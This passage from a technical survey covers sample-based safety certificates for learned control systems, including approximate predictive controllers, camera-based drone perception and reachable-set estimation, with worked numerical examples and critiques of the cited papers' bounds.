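The theorem assumes that the M controllers don't depend on the test flights. In the kite example, they are networks trained with different safety margins. Successive retrained versions also qualify if the engineer learns only whether each version passed. She trains a third version only if the first two failed, so she could have specified the whole sequence in advance.

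This no longer works if she looks at which gusts brought the drone down and adds them to the training data. The next version might pass only because it has learned to handle those particular gusts, and dividing β by M doesn't correct for that.

Partial information requires an intermediate number of flights. Suppose she sees a grade from one to ten after every failed test and lets it influence the next version. Over five rounds, she might have trained any of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 versions. She therefore has to divide β by 11,111, which raises the number of flights to 2,302.

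### Imitating a predictive controller

A model predictive controller (MPC) plans a sequence of commands over a short horizon by solving an optimization problem. It applies the first command, measures the new state and plans again. If the end of each plan is suitably constrained, engineers can prove that the closed loop is stable and respects its limits. But solving the problem at every step may take too long on a small computer, so engineers train a network to reproduce the MPC's commands.

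Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, found a way to carry the proof over to the network:

1. Choose a limit η on the error in each command.
2. Design an MPC that stays stable and within its constraints despite any command errors up to η.
3. Solve the MPC problem for many states and train the network on the results.
4. Run the network in closed loop from random initial states, and compare its command with the MPC's at every step.

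A run passes if the error stays within η until the system enters a small region around its target, where a simple controller with its own stability proof can take over. In such a run, the network acts like the MPC with a disturbance that the MPC tolerates, so the MPC's proof applies. The guarantee therefore extends beyond the end of the simulation, which testing a frozen network alone can't establish.

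Hertneck and colleagues tried this on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. They set η to 0.0051, for a coolant flow ranging from 0 to 2. An earlier MPC design would have tolerated errors of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve. They trained a small network on 1.6 million solved examples, and 99.87% of 34,980 test runs passed. By Hoeffding's inequality, at least 99% of initial states lead to a stable run that respects the constraints, with β = 0.01. The procedure took about 500 hours on a desktop computer. The network computed each command in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the MPC.

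Much of the testing was unnecessary, because binomial tail inversion supports the same claim with 662 runs and at most one failure. A network that fails in 0.13% of runs would pass that test about four times in five.

The stated confidence is also too high for the procedure as described, because it calculates β as if there were only one test. The procedure adds test runs until the bound is good enough, and if that doesn't happen, it retrains the network and repeats the test. Allowing for 100 tests would mean dividing β by 100, and Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 65,400 runs at the same pass rate.

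Later work still makes the comparison along whole runs. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, replace Hoeffding's inequality with an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance and can give a tighter bound when nearly all runs pass. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) applies the method to a power tool that receives a new command every millisecond. Its test runs use a learned model of the tool, so the bound applies to the model, and to the real tool only as far as the model is accurate.

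### Single steps and whole flights

Comparing the network with the MPC at randomly chosen states is simpler than simulating flights, but it gives a guarantee only for single steps, which can be much weaker than it looks.

Suppose a flight has 500 steps, and at each step the network fails with probability at most ε = 0.001. Adding these probabilities gives an upper bound of 50% on the chance of at least one failure during the flight. If the probability is exactly 0.001 at every step, the chance is 50% when each failing flight fails at exactly one step, 39% when steps fail independently, and 0.1% when the same flights fail at every step. The engineer can't tell from the per-step figure which case applies. For the drone, with 1,000 steps per flight, the bound is 100%, which is no guarantee.

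To guarantee a risk of at most 1% per flight in this way, she would need to show a risk of at most 10⁻⁵ per step. With β = 10⁻⁶, that takes about 1.38 million clean steps, each from a separate flight. If she counts whole flights instead, 1,375 clean flights are enough.

Even the 50% figure assumes that the 0.001 applies to the states the drone reaches at each step. If the engineer sampled states uniformly from a box instead, the controller might steer every flight into the 0.1% of states where it fails.

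Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) run into this limitation in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. They study the extra cost of a network's plan over the MPC's optimal plan, since a small enough difference at every state implies that the system settles near its target. They use a convex scenario program to fit a plane that lies above the cost of the network's plan at all sampled states. The plane has n + 1 coefficients for n state variables, so the convex scenario theorem applies with d = n + 1. They then use the plane to calculate an upper bound on the extra cost that holds for all but a fraction ε of initial states. They acknowledge that this doesn't by itself establish stability, because the closed loop might enter the states where the bound fails.

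### Covering every state

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, avoid this problem by bounding the network's error at every state, so they don't need a statistical test. They use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Let L_MPC and L_NN be the constants for the MPC and the network, and let η₀ be the largest error at any training point. At a distance r from the nearest training point, the two commands can have drifted apart by at most (L_MPC + L_NN)r, so the error is at most

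η₀ + (L_MPC + L_NN)r.

To keep this below η, the training points must be so dense that every state lies within

r = (η − η₀)/(L_MPC + L_NN)

of one of them.

The main example is a simulated reactor with four state variables. The allowed error was η = 0.05, a tenth of the command's range, and the planned error was η₀ = 0.01. L_MPC was estimated as 3.15, and the network was trained so that L_NN stayed below 3.5. These values gave r = 0.006 and required 6,417,883 training points. In 100 test runs with 16,000 steps in total, the largest error was 0.0009 and neither controller broke a constraint. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per command on average, about 35 times faster than the MPC.

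The certificate assumes that the system's equations are smooth and that the MPC's command varies smoothly with the state except on a set of states with zero volume. It also assumes bounded random noise with a continuous distribution, which keeps the system out of that set with probability one. Finally, each state must have a nearby training point in the same smooth region, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a dense grid doesn't guarantee this.

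They also estimated L_MPC from the MPC's slope at 10,000 states, but the slope could be steeper elsewhere. Even if those states were a random sample, the worst-case formula with β = 10⁻⁶ would show only that at most 0.14% of states have a steeper slope. The bound would still hold if L_MPC were as high as about 4.6, though, because the trained network's largest error at the training points was only 0.0014.

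The number of training points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The 6.4 million points in the reactor example correspond to about 50 values per variable. The drone's state has 12 variables, so the same density would require more than 10²⁰ points. The number of runs in Hertneck and colleagues' statistical test doesn't depend on the number of state variables.

Both methods also restrict the MPC in order to make it tolerate errors. An error in one command moves the next state slightly, and the deviation can grow at every later step. If a command error of η moves the next state by at most L_u η, and deviations grow by at most a factor L_x > 1 per step, the deviation after n steps is at most

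L_u η (L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1).

The MPC has to plan with a margin from its limits, and this margin grows the further ahead it plans. Alsmeier and colleagues calculate the margin for a model of a drone's vertical motion, with a permitted thrust error of 3 newtons and a small disturbance. After 29 steps, it removes 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the velocity range.

### Pick-to-Learn in experiments

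With Pick-to-Learn, an engineer can train on failed flights because the bound depends on how many of them are used in training. In December 2025, Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with other methods in several experiments.

One of them used a simple linear system with a single state variable and a controller with two parameters. A run lasts nine steps and fails if its total cost exceeds 4. The comparison was with PAC-Bayes, a method from learning theory that chooses a probability distribution over controllers. The engineer fixes an initial distribution before seeing the data, and the bound becomes looser the further her final distribution moves away from it. With N = 128 runs and β = 0.01, the averages over 10,000 repetitions were:

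| | Pick-to-Learn | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk bound | 0.294 | 0.353 |
| Actual risk | 0.164 | 0.179 |

Pick-to-Learn did better on both measures, but a holdout test might have done about as well. If a controller designed on half the runs failed in ten of the other 64, binomial tail inversion would also give a bound of 0.29.

Another experiment did use a neural network, to steer two robots through a narrow gap from random starting positions without colliding. Paccagnan and colleagues calculated risk bounds with β = 0.01. The earlier work that introduced the task gave no PAC-Bayes bounds for it, probably because they take too much computation. A run fails if its total cost, which combines control effort, distance from the target and collisions, exceeds 50. The bounds therefore limit the probability of a collision only if every collision pushes the cost above 50.

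In the third task, a simulated drone must reach a target region within 64 steps while avoiding unsafe areas. The existing method builds an abstraction, which divides the possible states into cells and estimates an interval for the probability of moving from one cell to another under each command. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case chance of success. For its guarantee to hold, all the intervals must contain the true probabilities with high confidence, which makes them wide.

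Paccagnan and colleagues used the same abstraction method inside Pick-to-Learn to design the policy, but with much less cautious intervals, because the guarantee no longer depended on them. With N = 50 disturbance records and β = 0.008, the certified probability of success averaged above 64%, compared with 38% for the abstraction method alone. The policy assigns commands to cells and is not a neural network, so the experiment supports the certification method rather than neural control in particular.

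Pick-to-Learn achieved this while counting each 64-step record as one scenario. The abstraction method treated the same records as 3,200 separate disturbances, which is valid here because the simulated disturbances are independent from step to step. Real gusts usually last longer than one step, which would violate this independence assumption but not the assumption behind Pick-to-Learn.

Kong, Donovan and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn*, apply the loop to a spacecraft landing under uncertain gravity. Covariance steering uses a simplified linear model to plan how the average state and the spread around it should develop. The resulting controller takes a planned command and adds a correction proportional to the deviation from the average, so it is not a network either. Pick-to-Learn selects the worst runs from a detailed simulator,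 and after each selection they tighten the constraints in the simplified model and solve it again.

The controller built with covariance steering alone was designed for a violation probability of at most 5%, but it failed in 9.6% of 1,000 fresh simulated runs. With Pick-to-Learn and 600 runs, the bound on the violation probability was 4.9% at β = 10⁻³, and the controller failed in 3.1% of the fresh runs.

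Kong and colleagues point out that the engineer must fix the rules for tightening the constraints before she draws the runs used for certification, though she can tune the rules on a separate batch. They added runs 100 at a time and stopped at the sixth stage, when the bound first fell below 5%. They say that β must be divided by the number of stages when picking the best bound from several stages, but they don't apply this correction when stopping at the first satisfactory bound. Stopping this way also depends on the results, so with six planned stages the probability of a wrong bound could be as high as 0.006 instead of 0.001.

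## What can sampling certify about a controller that acts on camera images?

In the examples so far, the drone's controller has received its position as numbers. Suppose instead that a camera photographs the landing pad 20 times a second, and a neural network estimates the drone's horizontal position from each image. The engineer wants every estimate to be within 0.5 m of the true position. She can't derive this from the laws of motion because no interpretable equation maps a physical state to a camera image, as *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out. The image also depends on sunlight, shadows and dirt on the lens, and a 512 × 512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. She can check the requirement only on labelled images, for which another instrument has recorded the true position.

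### Bounding the perception error

The modular approach keeps perception and control separate. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) describes the camera and its network as a single virtual sensor whose output is the true position plus an error v. The engineer finds a limit η on the error and designs a controller that tolerates any error up to η.

The limit comes from a scenario program with one variable:

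minimize η subject to η ≥ |vᵢ| for i = 1, …, N.

The solution is the largest error in the sample, so d = 1 and 1,375 scenarios are enough for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) solves the same kind of program for measurement noise in general, with a separate limit for each measured quantity. Three limits, one for each coordinate of the drone's position, would require 1,905 scenarios.

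A ten-second flight contains 200 images, so a bound for single images, like one for single time steps, guarantees little about whole flights. The engineer should therefore let vᵢ be the largest error during flight i. With 1,375 labelled flights, she can then claim that at most 1% of flights contain an error above η.

Suppose the largest error is 0.42 m. To see what the controller can tolerate, consider one horizontal direction and ignore the drone's momentum. Let pₖ be the drone's offset from its target at image k. The controller corrects a fraction a of the offset that the camera reports, and a gust pushes the drone by wₖ, which is at most w in size:

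pₖ₊₁ = pₖ − a(pₖ + vₖ) + wₖ.

For a between 0 and 1, it follows that

|pₖ₊₁| ≤ (1 − a)|pₖ| + aη + w.

If |pₖ| is at most η + w/a, the right-hand side is also at most η + w/a, so a drone that starts within this distance never leaves it. With a = 0.1 and w = 5 cm, the distance is 0.42 + 0.5 = 0.92 m, inside the one-metre zone. This controller tolerates errors up to 0.5 m, which is where the engineer's requirement comes from. At most 1% of flights contain an error larger than 0.42 m, so at most 1% leave the zone.

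Other methods apply the same idea to more realistic dynamics. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) presents a controller that chooses commands that remain safe despite a bounded measurement error, and tests it on a simulated Segway. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) uses data to learn how to construct a set around each estimate that contains the true value with high probability. A controller that used these sets landed a real quadcopter safely on a pad, while a baseline without them failed.

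### Errors differ from place to place

As in the downdraft example, the 1% bound can hold even if low sun dazzles the camera in, say, one flight out of 200 and the network is wrong by several metres each time.

A single limit can also be needlessly large. If the network's error above the pad is at most 5 cm but reaches 42 cm near the edge of the zone, the controller has to allow for 42 cm everywhere. The engineer could instead divide the zone into ten regions, give each its own limit, and minimize the sum of the limits. This program has d = 10, so it needs 3,260 flights, and at most 1% of flights will exceed the limit in any region they pass through.

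Even so, errors in a rarely visited region could exceed that region's limit nearly every time. To guarantee that this happens in at most 1% of images from each region, with a total β of 10⁻⁶, she needs 1,604 independent images from every region. For a region that appears in 1% of images, she would have to collect about 160,000 images at random or fly there deliberately. The guarantee would still be an average over the images from that region.

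Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, tested error limits set separately for each region on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images, and its errors vary strongly with position. They used 500 runs to choose the regions and 1,500 to set the limits, basing each limit on every run's largest error in that region. They then calculated, at 95% confidence, the sets of states the car could reach if all errors stayed within the limits. Compared with the best result from limits that varied with time instead of position, these sets were 21% narrower in total with seven regions and 79% wider with two. The calculation took 256 hours with seven regions, compared with 48 for the time-based limits, because sets that cross a boundary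 between regions have to be followed separately.

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the regions with a smooth error limit b(x), a polynomial in the state x. The method keeps the polynomial as low as possible but penalizes every sampled error that exceeds it. This closely resembles the relaxed scenario program, but the theory doesn't apply directly because the objective includes the polynomial's value at every sampled state, so removing any image can change the solution. Using a separate, fixed set of states for this part of the objective would avoid the problem.

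They instead measured how often the limit held at 500 random states. It held at 91.4% of them when fitted to 50 images and at 99% when fitted to 500 images. If this is treated as a holdout test, five failures in 500 states give an upper bound of 5.0% on the probability that the limit fails, at β = 10⁻⁶.

Their controller uses b(x) when it plans a route. In a simulated car park with an overhead camera, it steered around a patch the camera could hardly see. It broke a constraint in 1.6% of 750 runs, compared with 6.5% for a controller that planned as if perception were perfect. Their proof rules out violations if all its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in the runs with violations. They caution that the error limit is most reliable near the data used to fit it.

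### The controller affects which images the camera takes

Suppose the engineer collects her labelled images while a conventional controller with an accurate satellite receiver keeps the drone within 20 cm of its target, so all the images show the pad near the centre. When the camera-based controller takes over, an error pushes the drone sideways and the pad moves towards the edge of the image. The original sample contains no such images, and the network may be less accurate on them, so the next error may be larger.

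*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) deals with this by assuming an error limit only for states within a distance r, and then requiring the controller to keep the system there. In the one-direction example, this condition is

η + w/a ≤ r.

A limit of 0.42 m that holds out to r = 1 m meets the condition. If the engineer has images only out to 0.5 m, the condition fails because the drone could drift to 0.92 m. For the argument to work, the limit must also hold for every image within r, but a sample can show only that it holds for most of them, and the controller might steer the drone towards the exceptions.

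She can avoid this gap by recording the labelled flights with the final controller, as Geng, Waite and colleagues do. If she later changes the controller, the camera will record different images, so she will need new flights. Once she has 1,375 flights with the final controller, she can also count how many left the one-metre zone. If none did, the holdout test gives the same 1% bound without a model of the drone or a limit on the gusts. The perception limit is still useful for design because it shows how much error the controller has to tolerate.

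### Flying on generated images

An end-to-end controller turns pixels directly into motor commands, so there is no position estimate to check. The engineer can still test whole flights in a simulator that renders the images. Each scenario includes the initial state, the gusts and anything that affects the images, such as lighting and weather. The holdout test works as before, regardless of the number of pixels, but its bound applies only to the simulator's images.

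Drawing the scenarios requires a probability distribution over everything that affects the images. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* that this is much harder to obtain than a distribution over initial states. They therefore sample only the initial states and consider the worst case over appearances.

In place of the camera they use a generator, a neural network that produces an image from the state and ten further numbers, called latent variables. These variables stand for differences in lighting, road texture and surroundings. The method has three steps:

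1. Draw N random initial states.
2. For each one, use a formal verification tool to enclose all the states that the vehicle could reach within K steps, whatever values the latent variables take.
3. Count the initial states for which the whole enclosure is safe.

Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle stays safe for K steps. Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000. At β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 6.0 percentage points below the share of sampled initial states that pass, so it would be only 94.0% even if all of them passed. Binomial tail inversion would give 99.3% in that case.

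They tried this on an aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane flight simulator, a car following a lane in the CARLA driving simulator, and a physical car at one-tenth scale. For each simulator, they trained the generator on 20,000 images with known states. For the physical car, they adapted the CARLA generator using 400 hand-labelled images. They also trained the controllers to be easier to verify, by penalizing fast growth of the enclosures and training them more often on difficult initial states. The certified probability of staying in the lane was significantly higher than for three existing methods, and driving performance was about the same. All the images were greyscale and only 8 × 16 pixels.

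To apply the result to the real camera, they assume that for every real image, the generator can produce an image of the same state within a distance κ of the real one. The verification then allows for an extra error of κ in the image. They suggest that this assumption is reasonable with enough training data and a sufficiently rich generator.

The method also lets the latent variables change at every step, so it includes sequences in which the lighting flickers in ways that never happen. Geng, Li and colleagues removed the latent variables, which made their safety bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower. But their generator produces only one image per state, so it can't represent a change in lighting.

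Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use latent variables that represent physical conditions. They verify a car that must brake before an obstacle for every initial distance and speed, so no part of the guarantee depends on sampling. On 32 × 32 colour images, they proved 4,677 of 10,000 cells of initial states safe and found an unsafe run in 3,498. Nearly all the remaining cells were still unanalysed.

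The verification took 550 hours on GPUs. Ten hours was enough to verify 120 cells with a small perception network, but only 10 with a larger one that had less than half the distance error. A sampling test only needs to run the network, so it can handle much larger ones.

### Calculating the image from geometry

In simple scenes, an engineer can calculate how the image changes with the state. If the drone hovers 3 m above the pad and its camera has a focal length of 300 pixels, moving 10 cm sideways shifts the pad by 300 × 0.1/3 = 10 pixels in the image. Network verification usually allows each pixel value to change slightly, but this shift can change thousands of pixel values, and limits wide enough to include it would be useless.

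In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) divide the scene into objects and describe how each one shifts or rotates with the state. For a range of states, they calculate upper and lower limits on every pixel of each object and combine them into limits on the whole image. They pass these limits through the controller and the equations of motion to enclose all possible next states, and repeat this for later steps.

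Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. Bounding one image of that size took between 4 and 26 seconds. The enclosures contain every state the simulated system can reach, but they become looser over time, usually more so at higher resolutions. The researchers acknowledge that real scenes would require a further guarantee connecting them to the simulation.

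These methods make different assumptions about images:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Assumption about images |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error limit from whole flights | Most flights | Future images arise as in the labelled flights, with the same controller |
| End-to-end tests in a simulator | Most flights | The simulator's images follow the same distribution as the camera's |
| Semi-probabilistic verification | Most initial states, with any latent values | The generator can come within κ of every real image |
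| Geometric verification | Every initial state in the chosen set | Known objects move as the model specifies, with no other changes in appearance |

Sampling could help replace the assumption about κ with a measured value. For each of 1,375 labelled flights with the final controller, the engineer could find the generated image closest to each real one and record the largest distance. If she sets κ to the largest distance recorded across all flights, at most 1% of flights will contain a real image further than κ from its closest generated one. If all 2,000 initial states then pass formal verification with this κ, binomial tail inversion limits the share of unsafe initial states to 0.7%. The total risk is therefore at most 1.7%, with a combined β of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

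However, κ might be too large for the verification to succeed. The colour images that Akinwande and colleagues generated scored an average of 0.82 for similarity to held-out frames, where 1 means identical, and κ would have to cover the worst image in 1,375 flights.

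## How are reachable sets estimated from sampled trajectories?

The reachable set of a system at a particular time contains every state the system could be in, given its possible starting states and disturbances. If a drone's reachable set after ten seconds stays clear of a mast near the landing pad, the drone can't be touching the mast at that moment. Some verification methods for camera-based controllers enclose every state the vehicle could reach, but they need equations for the vehicle and a model of its images. An engineer who has only a simulator or a log of past flights can instead estimate the reachable set from samples.

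Each scenario now produces one endpoint z, the 12 numbers that describe the drone's state at the end of the flight. An estimated set fails on a scenario when z lies outside it. A large enough set always passes, so the engineer wants the smallest set that contains a new endpoint with probability at least 1 − ε. The sampled version of this problem is to find the smallest set that contains all N sampled endpoints.

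### Boxes and ellipsoids

*Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization* (Devonport and Arcak, 2020) solves this problem for several simple shapes. A box has a lower and an upper limit for each of the n state variables, so d = 2n. These limits are the smallest and largest sampled values of each variable, so finding them doesn't require an optimizer.

An ellipsoid can also tilt, which saves volume when, for example, drones that have drifted to the right are usually still moving right. It consists of all z with

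‖Az − b‖ ≤ 1,

where A is a symmetric n × n matrix and b is a list of n numbers. This constraint is convex in A and b. The volume is proportional to 1/det A, so Devonport and Arcak minimize −log det A, which is also convex. A has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, and the convex scenario theorem applies with d = n(n + 1)/2 + n.

For the drone, the box has 24 design variables and needs about 5,470 flights at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. The ellipsoid has 90 variables and needs about 14,220. The length of the gust records doesn't affect either number.

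Devonport and Arcak tried the method on a powered leg brace that helps its user stand up from a chair in 3.5 seconds. Their model has six state variables and 12 parameters that depend on the user's weight. With ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, a closed formula required 1,510 simulated runs for a general ellipsoid and 1,036 for one whose axes line up with the state variables. For the general ellipsoid, the simulations took over an hour and the optimization 24 seconds.

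In a check with 46,052 new runs, the ellipsoids computed for the beginning, middle and end of the movement each contained between 99.3% and 99.8% of the sampled states, above the guaranteed 95%. That guarantee applies to each of the three moments separately, so the guarantee for all three together is only 85%.

The guarantee, like any bound on V, doesn't limit how far outside the set an endpoint may land. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) addresses a separate question, how closely a sampled set can match the true one geometrically.

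### Sets that can bend

Suppose the mast stands in the drone's path, and gusts push the drone past it on the left in some flights and on the right in others. A convex set that contains both groups of endpoints will also contain places between them, including the mast, so the engineer gets a false alarm.

Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions*, use polynomials to describe more flexible shapes. Let m(z) list all products of the state variables up to degree k, including the constant 1. Averaging m(zᵢ)m(zᵢ)ᵀ over the sampled endpoints gives a matrix M. The inverse Christoffel function is

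C(z) = m(z)ᵀ M⁻¹ m(z),

and the estimated reachable set is a sublevel set, which contains every z with C(z) ≤ α. The engineer can set α to the largest value of C at any sampled endpoint.

The value 1/C(z) is the smallest average of p(zᵢ)² over the sampled endpoints zᵢ, among all polynomials p of degree at most k with p(z) = 1. If z lies among the endpoints, a polynomial that equals 1 at z also tends to be sizeable at nearby endpoints, so C(z) is moderate. If z is far from the data, some polynomial equals 1 at z and is nearly zero at every endpoint, so C(z) is very large. The set is an ellipsoid when k = 1, and higher degrees allow it to curve or split into separate pieces on either side of the mast.

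The guarantee comes from statistical learning theory, so the sample size grows with the VC dimension. C is a polynomial of degree 2k. With 12 state variables and k = 2, it has 1,820 coefficients, so the VC dimension is at most 1,820. The engineer needs fewer flights if she computes M from one batch and sets α with another. She then chooses only α using the second batch, so 1,375 flights in that batch are enough for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. The first batch needs at least 91 flights because M has 91 rows and can't be inverted with fewer.

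### Testing the set on fresh samples

*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends an ordinary holdout test for the finished set. In its examples, the set is the region where the sum of two or three bell-shaped functions exceeds a threshold, and fitting those functions is a nonconvex problem. An earlier paper, *Nonconvex scenario optimization for data-driven reachability* (Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak, 2024), certified such sets with wait-and-judge bounds, which required solving the problem again with each endpoint left out in turn.

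The 2025 comparison gave each method 3,000 endpoints, with β = 10⁻⁹. One system was the Duffing oscillator, a two-variable system that can behave chaotically, on which researchers have also compared Pick-to-Learn with conformal prediction. The other was a simulated quadrotor with six state variables:

| System | Method | Bound on the risk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | Holdout, 1,500 to fit and 1,500 to test | 1.8% | 10–15 seconds |
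| Oscillator | Wait-and-judge, all 3,000 | 3.5% | 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor | Holdout, 1,000 to fit and 2,000 to test | 1.9% | 35–50 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Wait-and-judge, all 3,000 | 5.1% | 5.5 hours |

The holdout rows show the best of nine splits, and selecting the best hardly matters at such a small β. Very uneven splits did badly. For the oscillator, the bound was 78% when only ten endpoints were used for fitting and 87% when only ten were used for testing.

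### Covering the whole flight

A reachable set for one time step doesn't show whether the drone hit something earlier. A reachable tube contains a set for each time step, and a trajectory fails if it leaves the tube at any step. Dietrich and colleagues built a tube for a linear system with two state variables and tested it on 1,500 new trajectories. Of these, 138 left the tube, which gave an upper bound of 14.4% on the probability that a trajectory fails, at β = 10⁻⁹.

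*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) also treats each trajectory as one scenario, and it relaxes the constraints so that outliers don't inflate the tube. The optimization minimizes the total size of the sets plus a penalty, weighted by ρ, on the slack variables ξᵢ. Each trajectory has a single ξᵢ, which measures the farthest it gets from the tube at any step. A larger ρ therefore gives a larger tube that excludes fewer trajectories. The complexity, which determines the risk bound, is the number of trajectories that leave the tube or touch its boundary.

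Pantazis and Chong tested balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes on a two-variable system over 25 steps. A zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with a limit on each weight. The zonotopes fitted the data more tightly but needed more trajectories for the same guarantee. The tubes also had to allow for small shifts of every sampled trajectory, which gives a further guarantee that holds if the distribution changes by up to a given Wasserstein distance. In every test, the measured failure rate stayed below the bound.

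### Correcting a learned safe set

An engineer may also want to know which starting states allow the drone to avoid a collision. Let l(z) be the distance from state z to the collision region, negative inside it. For a given controller, let J(z) be the smallest value of l during a flight that starts at z. The value function W(z) is the largest J(z) that any controller can achieve, so a safe flight from z exists when W(z) > 0.

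Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes W by solving a partial differential equation, usually on a grid of states. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) consider grid methods impractical beyond about five variables. DeepReach, a tool by Bansal and Claire Tomlin, instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation approximately. The network's gradient also provides a controller, which steers towards states with higher values. But the network makes errors, so it may give a positive value to a state from which the system crashes under this controller.

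Lin and Bansal correct for this by trusting only states whose learned value exceeds some level c. Their earlier method accepted a level only if no sampled state above it failed, so a few bad states could rule out much of the safe set. The newer method allows failures:

1. Choose c and draw N random states with learned values above it.
2. Simulate the learned controller from each state and count the failures, k.
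3. Solve B(N, ε, k) = β for ε, which bounds the share of unsafe states above c.

The main example has three cars that drive at constant speed and steer to avoid each other. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, for a total of nine state variables. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, lowering the certified share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the safe set by 45%.

If the network is too inaccurate, changing c doesn't help much. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain it to predict the simulated outcome J. Overestimating safety is the dangerous error, so they give underestimates only a thousandth of the weight. They then certify the retrained network in the same way. At ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires about 368,000 simulated runs even if none fails, the volumes of the safe sets were:

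| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

Lin and Bansal derive their bound from both scenario theory and conformal prediction. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, found a mistake in the conformal derivation. The derivation calculates the error rate from the observed number of failures, but in conformal prediction the user must fix that rate before seeing the data. The bound is still correct because it is the binomial tail inversion for a holdout test of any fixed set. If an engineer compares several values of c, the error probabilities for those values add up.

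The simulations include no disturbances. The certified share is also for states drawn at random from the safe set, so the cars could fail more often if real traffic tends to put them in the difficult states.

### Certificates for a drone race

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) combines a rough certificate for the whole state space with local ones computed during flight. In the paper's simulated race, a drone must overtake an opponent and reach a gate first, while avoiding the air that the opponent's rotors push down. The state has 12 variables, three for position and three for velocity for each drone. A learned controller flies the drone when a certificate covers the current state. Otherwise, a predictive controller tries to steer the drone back to a certified region.

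The global certificate uses 158 sampled pairs of simulated flights. The two flights in each pair start from nearby states and follow the same commands. The largest distance between the two flights in any pair is recorded at each of 30 time steps. This is a scenario program with one variable for each step, with violation probability ε = 0.1 and confidence parameter β = 0.001. If a simulated flight keeps a large enough margin from every constraint, flights that stay within these distances of it are safe too.

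Their theorem applies ε = 0.1 to the whole flight, but the proof only shows that each step exceeds its limit with probability at most 0.1. The proof then combines the limits for many steps without adding up these probabilities. Thirty probabilities of 0.1 add up to 3, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Even the exact one-variable formula, which gives 4.3% per step for 158 pairs, gives a sum above 1, although the actual risk may be much lower.

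Treating each pair of flights as one scenario would fix the proof. If the 30 limits are the variables of a single program, the convex scenario theorem requires about 490 pairs for ε = 0.1, while the existing 158 pairs give a bound of about 30%. Fixing the relative sizes of the limits using separate data, then choosing only a common scale factor, leaves one variable, so 66 pairs are enough.

The local certificates have a different weakness. When the drone is outside the global region, the algorithm places a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary and simulates flights from 158 random states in the ball. If any flight fails, the algorithm shrinks the ball to exclude the failures and draws a new batch, repeating this until every flight in a batch succeeds. Smith and colleagues treat the last batch as the test and the earlier ones as part of the design. They acknowledge that they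 have not certified the full procedure, in which a bad ball may get several chances to pass.

By a union bound, this gap is probably small here. If more than 10% of the states in a ball are unsafe, the probability that all 158 flights succeed is below 0.9¹⁵⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In a timing test, the local procedure ran in 47% of 1,423 control steps. Even with ten batches at each of those steps, the probability of ever accepting such a ball would be at most about 0.0004, which is below their β.

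The permitted failure rate of 10% is a bigger limitation. Smith and colleagues also point out that their bounds apply to the states they sample, which may differ from those the drone meets in a race. In simulations from 500 starting states, the combined system succeeded more often than any alternative they tested, including the learned controller alone. But it took 126 milliseconds on average to choose each command, and the controller needs a new one every 100 milliseconds.

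### Convex hulls and random sets

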